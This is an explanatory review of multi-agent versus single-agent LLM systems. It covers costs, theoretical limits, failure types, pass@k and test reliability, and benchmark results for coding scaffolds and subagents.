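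Anthropic reports that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. Coleman attributes the extra tokens to giving several agents the same background, sending messages between them and summarising results for handovers. Dividing the work can save some tokens because no agent has to keep rereading notes on all 65 companies, but in Anthropic's experience it adds more than it saves.

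Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, prove some limits on these savings for idealised models. A single agent can always imitate a team by playing each role in turn, with about the same total computation. A team can therefore save time but can't reduce the total work by more than a constant factor. (The proof assumes that one agent can hold the whole input.) Three kinds of problem behave differently when several agents each hold part of the input:

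- To look up one entry in a long list, the agent that holds it simply reports it. More agents can hold a longer list, at almost no cost in messages or time.
- To find out whether a row of digits has an odd number of ones, each agent can check its own section, after which pairs of agents combine their results. With 1,024 digits and 32 agents, this takes about 32 + 5 = 37 steps instead of 1,024, but every agent has to send its result.
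- To find the friend of someone's boss, the agents have to identify the boss before anyone can look up the friend. More agents don't shorten this chain, and each extra step needs another message.

Finance questions resemble a set of separate lookups, while crafting is closer to the chain of questions. As with the row of digits, a task that looks sequential can still be divided if agents can work out partial results separately and combine them later. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that if several agents can solve a problem with a fixed number of messages, however long the input, a single agent can solve it in a fixed number of steps. Saving more than a constant amount of time on long inputs therefore requires communication that grows with the input.

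A multi-agent system can also be slower than a single agent. Cornelißen reports that one customer in Anthropic's October article found that a single agent ran about twice as fast as its multi-agent system. Agents save no time when they mostly wait for one another, and each handover adds a delay.

### How teams fail

Mert Cemri and colleagues examined transcripts from several popular multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They identified 14 types of failure in three groups:

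- **Specification.** An agent ignores a requirement or its assigned role, repeats finished steps, loses track of the earlier conversation or doesn't recognise when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents.** An agent fails to ask for missing information, withholds something another agent needs, ignores what another agent wrote or drifts away from the task.
- **Verification.** The team stops too early, or checks its result incompletely or wrongly.

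People who classified the same transcripts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The categories help diagnose what went wrong in a particular run, but they don't show how many failures come from using a team, because a single agent can also ignore a requirement, repeat a step or stop too early. Only failures in the middle group mostly require more than one agent.

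Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams made fewer errors of two kinds than the baseline. Agents left out something they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline, and the rate of contradictions was 9.1%, compared with 12.3% to 18.7%. But teams also introduced coordination failures, such as misread messages or two agents claiming the same work. These were rare in centralized teams (1.8%) and decentralized ones (3.2%) but common in hybrid teams (12.4%), which have the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

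An orchestrator that checks the work seems to catch real mistakes, but centralized teams solved no more tasks on average than single agents did. The paper estimates from token patterns that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. Measured by failed tasks, however, the error rates of teams were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

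### Runs with hundreds or thousands of agents

Several projects in 2026 used far larger teams than any of these experiments. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century.

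Smaller teams have also produced large projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel on three kinds of processor. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about 20 cents a line.

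In another project, agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they finished in just under two weeks and generated about six billion output tokens. At the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.5, those tokens would cost about $150,000. A single agent writing 100 tokens per second would need almost two years to generate them, so finishing in weeks required parallel work.

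These runs show what large teams can achieve, but none of the accounts includes an equal-cost comparison with a single agent or with agents that don't communicate, so they don't show how much communication contributed.

The Fermat project comes closest to showing what coordination added. According to Columbia DAPLab (2026), early attempts failed because agents lost track of their progress and duplicated each other's work. The agents succeeded after the researchers gave them Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others and lets agents search for results already proved. Other things may have changed between the attempts, so this isn't a controlled test. The platform also seems to have helped more through a shared, machine-checked record than through conversation. In November, Anthropic announced that 1,000 agents had reproduced the formal proof using general tools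 and a shared database.

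## Coding, where answers can be tested

In most of the experiments so far, only another model could judge an answer before the final scoring. Code is easier to judge because a computer can run it. Suppose two agents agree that a function for finding a median is correct. Running it on a list of four numbers might show that it crashes, a bug the agents might have missed however long they talked. A scaffold can run code whether it contains one agent or ten, so a fair comparison has to let the single model run code too, as with any other verifier.

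A method's score also depends on which tests it can run: examples in the problem statement, tests the model wrote, or the hidden tests that determine the score. A method that uses the scoring tests to choose among its attempts gets credit whenever any attempt is right. A programmer who asks for a new function usually has no such tests.

### Solving a problem and knowing which attempt solved it

Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval, estimate it by generating $n$ programs, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counting the number $c$ that pass the tests:

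$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs chosen at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If three of ten programs pass and $k = 2$, there are 45 possible pairs, and in 21 of them both programs are wrong. The estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. A simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7², gives 0.51. This method gives estimates that are too low on average because it allows the same wrong program to be drawn twice.

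The formula assumes that the $n$ programs are independent attempts at the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against setting $n$ to the number of tests run on a single program, which measures something else.

A high pass@k doesn't mean that a user would receive a correct program. Codex-S, an early OpenAI programming model, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample each. With 100 samples, at least one was correct on 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues chose the sample with the highest average log-probability, without running any tests, the score was 44.5%, a gain of 6.8 points out of a possible 39.8.

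Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, extended repeated sampling to real software projects. On SWE-bench Lite, the DeepSeek-Coder-V2 model solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. These attempts cost $0.0072 each, so 250 of them cost $1.80 per issue. Smaller numbers of attempts were better value:

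| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Cost for 300 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The DeepSeek scores for several attempts count an issue as solved if any attempt passed the scoring tests. Someone without those tests would have to pick one of the five edits, and a random pick would be right only about 16% of the time. On MATH problems in the same paper, which have no such tests, raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased the share with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share answered correctly using the best selection method, out of voting and two methods that used a scoring model, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

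Even real tests are sometimes unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates how such mistakes limit repeated sampling. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability $p$, and that the tests accept a correct program with probability $\tau$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. If the user submits a random program from those that pass, the chance of success after $N$ attempts is

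$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

In a hypothetical example, a model writes a correct program 20% of the time, and 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones pass its tests. Ten attempts include at least one correct program 89% of the time, but the submitted program is correct only 67% of the time. More attempts can't raise the 67% above about 70%, because about 30% of the programs that pass are wrong.

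A fixed set of tests can also become less reliable as models improve. Iyengar compared HumanEval's original tests with a much more thorough set. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes that a small set of simple tests misses.

### Software companies made of agents

MetaGPT and ChatDev, both released in 2023, divide programming among the roles of a software company. In MetaGPT, a product manager turns the request into a requirements document, an architect designs the program, a project manager assigns the work, an engineer writes the code and another engineer tests it. The agents mainly exchange structured documents. ChatDev moves through design, coding and testing. At each step, two agents, such as a programmer and a reviewer, talk until they agree on a result.

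MetaGPT's developers reported a HumanEval score of 85.9%, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4 alone. MetaGPT scored 81.7% without the step in which its engineer agent runs the code and fixes errors. The engineer used the system's own tests in this step, not the benchmark's. Running the code added 4.2 points, and the roles, documents and extra calls together account for the other 14.7. The comparison soon became outdated. A GPT-4 version from April 2024 scored 89.6% with one answer per problem, and in Gao and colleagues' tests GPT-4o did much better alone than inside MetaGPT.

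ChatDev's developers tested whole programs instead of single functions. They reported that 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's, and that ChatDev used about 23,000 tokens per program and MetaGPT about 29,000. MetaGPT's developers had found that MetaGPT's programs ran more reliably than ChatDev's on their own set of tasks. A program that runs may still not do what the user asked, so these figures are weak evidence of correctness.

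Making an agent the tester doesn't ensure that it finds the faults. In Sander and colleagues' three-agent team on Terminal-Bench, a tester could send work back to the agent that did it. In 72% of runs with GPT-5-mini, the tester never sent any work back, although the team solved only 34% of the tasks. Some of those runs may have timed out before it could, but the tester probably approved many wrong solutions.

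### Retrying instead of debugging

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested whether three elaborate coding agents with high reported scores on HumanEval did better than simply trying again. LDB steps through a running program to find a fault, Reflexion has the model write down why an attempt failed before it tries again, and LATS searches a tree of possible programs. These are mostly elaborate ways of using one or two models, so the results bear more on complexity in general than on conversation between agents.

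The researchers compared them with three simple methods, which stop as soon as a program passes the example tests in the problem description:

- "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times at temperature zero, where its output still varies slightly.
- "Warming" also makes up to five calls but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way.
- "Escalation" starts with a small Llama model and moves to GPT-3.5, a larger Llama model and finally GPT-4.

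The table gives averages over five runs, with the total cost of all 164 problems at April 2024 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB, GPT-4 writes and GPT-3.5 debugs | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| LDB, GPT-4 does both | 93.3% | $6.36 |
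| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming was as accurate as the best version of LDB and cost less than 40% as much. It solved about six more problems than a single GPT-4 answer for an extra 52 cents, or roughly nine cents per additional problem. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and was less accurate than a single answer. The cheaper version of LDB cost slightly less than any of the GPT-4 retry methods and was 1.4 points more accurate than a single answer.

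None of the simple methods used the hidden tests that determined the score, so escalation sometimes accepted programs from the cheaper models that passed the examples but failed those tests. As a result, it scored below GPT-4 alone, though it cost less. With older, June 2023 versions of the OpenAI models, escalation scored 87.6% for $0.42, while GPT-4 alone scored 86.5% for $2.94.

HumanEval functions are short, and running a few example tests usually reveals an incorrect one. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that planning, reflection and debugging might help more on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

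### Repairing real projects

On SWE-bench, a model has to find the relevant code before it can fix it. SWE-agent, an early scaffold, gives one agent special commands for searching and editing files and lets it decide what to do next. Agentless, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes most of those decisions. Its program always follows the same three stages:

1. The model narrows down the location of the fault from files to functions to lines.
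2. It writes several possible edits.
3. The program runs tests on the edits and chooses among those that do best by majority vote.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per issue, while SWE-agent solved 18.3% at $2.53. Agentless used the project's existing tests and tests that the model wrote to reproduce the fault, but it had no access to the new tests that check whether an issue is fixed. The scoring also includes many of the existing tests, so any scaffold that can run them has access to some of the tests that determine its score.

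Later scaffolds became simpler in a different way. Mini-SWE-agent has about a hundred lines of code and gives one agent only a command line. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 in a minimal scaffold of this kind outscored OpenAI's own Codex. The fixed stages of Agentless compensated for models that had trouble navigating large projects, and newer models seem to need less of that help.

Some evidence suggests that a scaffold can be too simple. In *AgentBetta* (2026), SWE-agent succeeded in 75% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified, while a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls succeeded in none. But this test covered only eight issues, with two runs each and a strict limit on model calls.

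By late 2026, SWE-bench Verified was too close to saturation to settle such questions, although *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) still describes SWE-bench as the de facto benchmark for coding agents. Iyengar found that 175 submitted systems had together solved 474 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, or 94.8%. The best single model has since reached 97%, which suggests that better models have mattered more than the variety of scaffolds. SWE-bench was also never a promising benchmark for teams, because a typical fix changes a few lines in one place. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, no team beat a single agent on it.

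### Subagents switched on and off

Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code now let a main agent start subagents while it works, and the main agent decides whether to start any, how many, and what each should do. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested each tool on 354 tasks, once with subagents allowed and once without, with the same model, prompt and time limit both times. Codex used GPT-5.4, Claude Code used Claude Opus 5 and Kimi Code used Kimi K3. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780.

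The table shows the share of tasks whose solutions passed every scoring test, first without subagents and then with them. RepoZero tasks require translating a program into another language, NL2Repo tasks require building a Python library from a written description, and LoopsBench tasks involve long sequences of changes to one project.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
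| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0% → 71.0% | 83.0% → 59.0% | 77.0% → 59.0% |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0% → 40.7% | 42.7% → 26.7% | 37.3% → 38.7% |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6% → 57.7% | 57.7% → 65.4% | 57.7% → 46.2% |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4% → 25.0% | 7.1% → 21.4% | 25.0% → 25.0% |

Subagents did not improve Codex's score on SWE-bench and greatly lowered the scores of the other two tools. The gains came on larger projects, but those samples are small, and Claude Code's 14.3-point gain on LoopsBench amounts to four tasks. Across all the benchmarks, allowing subagents multiplied token use by 1.4 to 3.3, depending on the tool, and the average run took longer in 14 of the 15 combinations of tool and benchmark. Codex's overall score rose slightly, but its tokens per solved task rose from 7.7 million to 24.1 million.

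Li and colleagues argue that subagents extend what a coding tool can do, because some tasks were solved only with subagents and others only without them. On SWE-bench, Codex solved nine tasks of each kind. But the study ran each setting only once, and two runs with identical settings would also differ. The two runs together solved 80 of the 100 tasks, which could equally be a reason to make a second independent attempt.

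The researchers also read all 1,062 runs that allowed subagents and found 804 coordination failures. A third involved shared files or a shared environment, for example when one agent overwrote another's work. Another 35% came from starting so many subagents that the time ran out, or from stopping them before they finished. In one run, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a tool for processing genetic sequences. It gave 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them, assuming they had two hours. Only two reported back before the deadline, and the main agent never tested the combined program, which passed 92 of 440 tests.

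These failures depend partly on the deadline, so a longer one might have reduced the losses. When subagents did help, they usually built separate parts, tried alternative solutions or checked the main agent's assumptions. In one LoopsBench task, for example, a subagent found a mathematical requirement that the main agent used to correct its code. An agent without subagents failed that task.

### Subagents at equal cost

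Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, gave agents up to four hours and recorded how their scores rose with time and money. They drew 30 tasks at random from NL2Repo and 30 from ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild an existing program. The agent can run the original and compare outputs, but it can't see the scoring tests. The scores are the average share of those tests the finished program passed. Costs for all three models use GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect differences in token use.

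| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 → $11.56 | 27 → 19 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 → $18.32 | 39 → 40 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 → $5.52 | 18 → 24 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 → $14.30 | 61 → 52 |

Adding subagents raised scores by 1.2 to 4.7 points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as using a single agent. More than half of the largest gain came from one task, and the median gain with GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.5 points. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well on both benchmarks. When the subagents used the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, scores fell below the single agent's on both benchmarks, and the cost was still higher.

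Running a single agent twice and keeping the better program might be better value than using subagents. Two runs of the same setup with GPT-5.6 Sol differed by about seven points per ProgramBench task on average, so keeping the better one would add about 3.5 points over a single run. This would cost about $11 per task, whereas a run with subagents cost $18 and gained 1.2 points. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this approach, which would require a way to tell which program was better, perhaps by comparing both with the original on many inputs.

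The researchers looked for the source of the gain on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, where subagents helped GPT-5.6 Sol more. A single agent usually stopped once its own checks passed, and those checks were often too narrow. On a database tool, for instance, its tests never connected to a database. So the researchers added an instruction telling the single agent to try out the original program's whole interface before writing code, and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing.

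| Model | One agent | Gain from subagents | Gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction raised the cost by 50%, while subagents raised it by 275%. On average, the instruction achieved about three-quarters of the gain from subagents, but much of this came from a few tasks. The median gain was 1.3 points from the instruction and 4.9 from subagents. GPT-6.1 Sol worked about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping, so there was less for either method to add.

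The strongest evidence for subagents came from much longer runs, in which the agents were automatically prompted to continue whenever they stopped. On one of three hard tasks, building a tool to display differences between files, the team finished clearly ahead of the single agent at equal cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team divided its program into 22 files. Better organisation may have made the team's code easier to improve, but there was only one run of each kind. On a second task, the team and the single agent performed about equally well.

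The team did worse on the third task, a compiler. Its main agent added an error check that rejected every program containing an import line. The agent then ran 27 tests of its own, all on one-line programs, and didn't notice the mistake. Such oversights are the main weakness of letting agents choose their own tests, and adding agents doesn't prevent them if they all overlook the same kind of input.

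Some of the benefit in long runs came from starting with an empty context, which doesn't require a team. The researchers restarted a single agent on its own unfinished code every three hours. In all six comparisons, it improved faster at first than an agent that continued its old conversation. A new team starting from the same code and spending the same amount of money did no better than the restarted agent.

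A smaller test with Claude Code and Opus 5.5 gave similar results. On ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. On ten NL2Repo tasks, where the agent had no original program to compare against, the average fell from 94.4% to 90.5%, mostly because the team left out some required code on one task.
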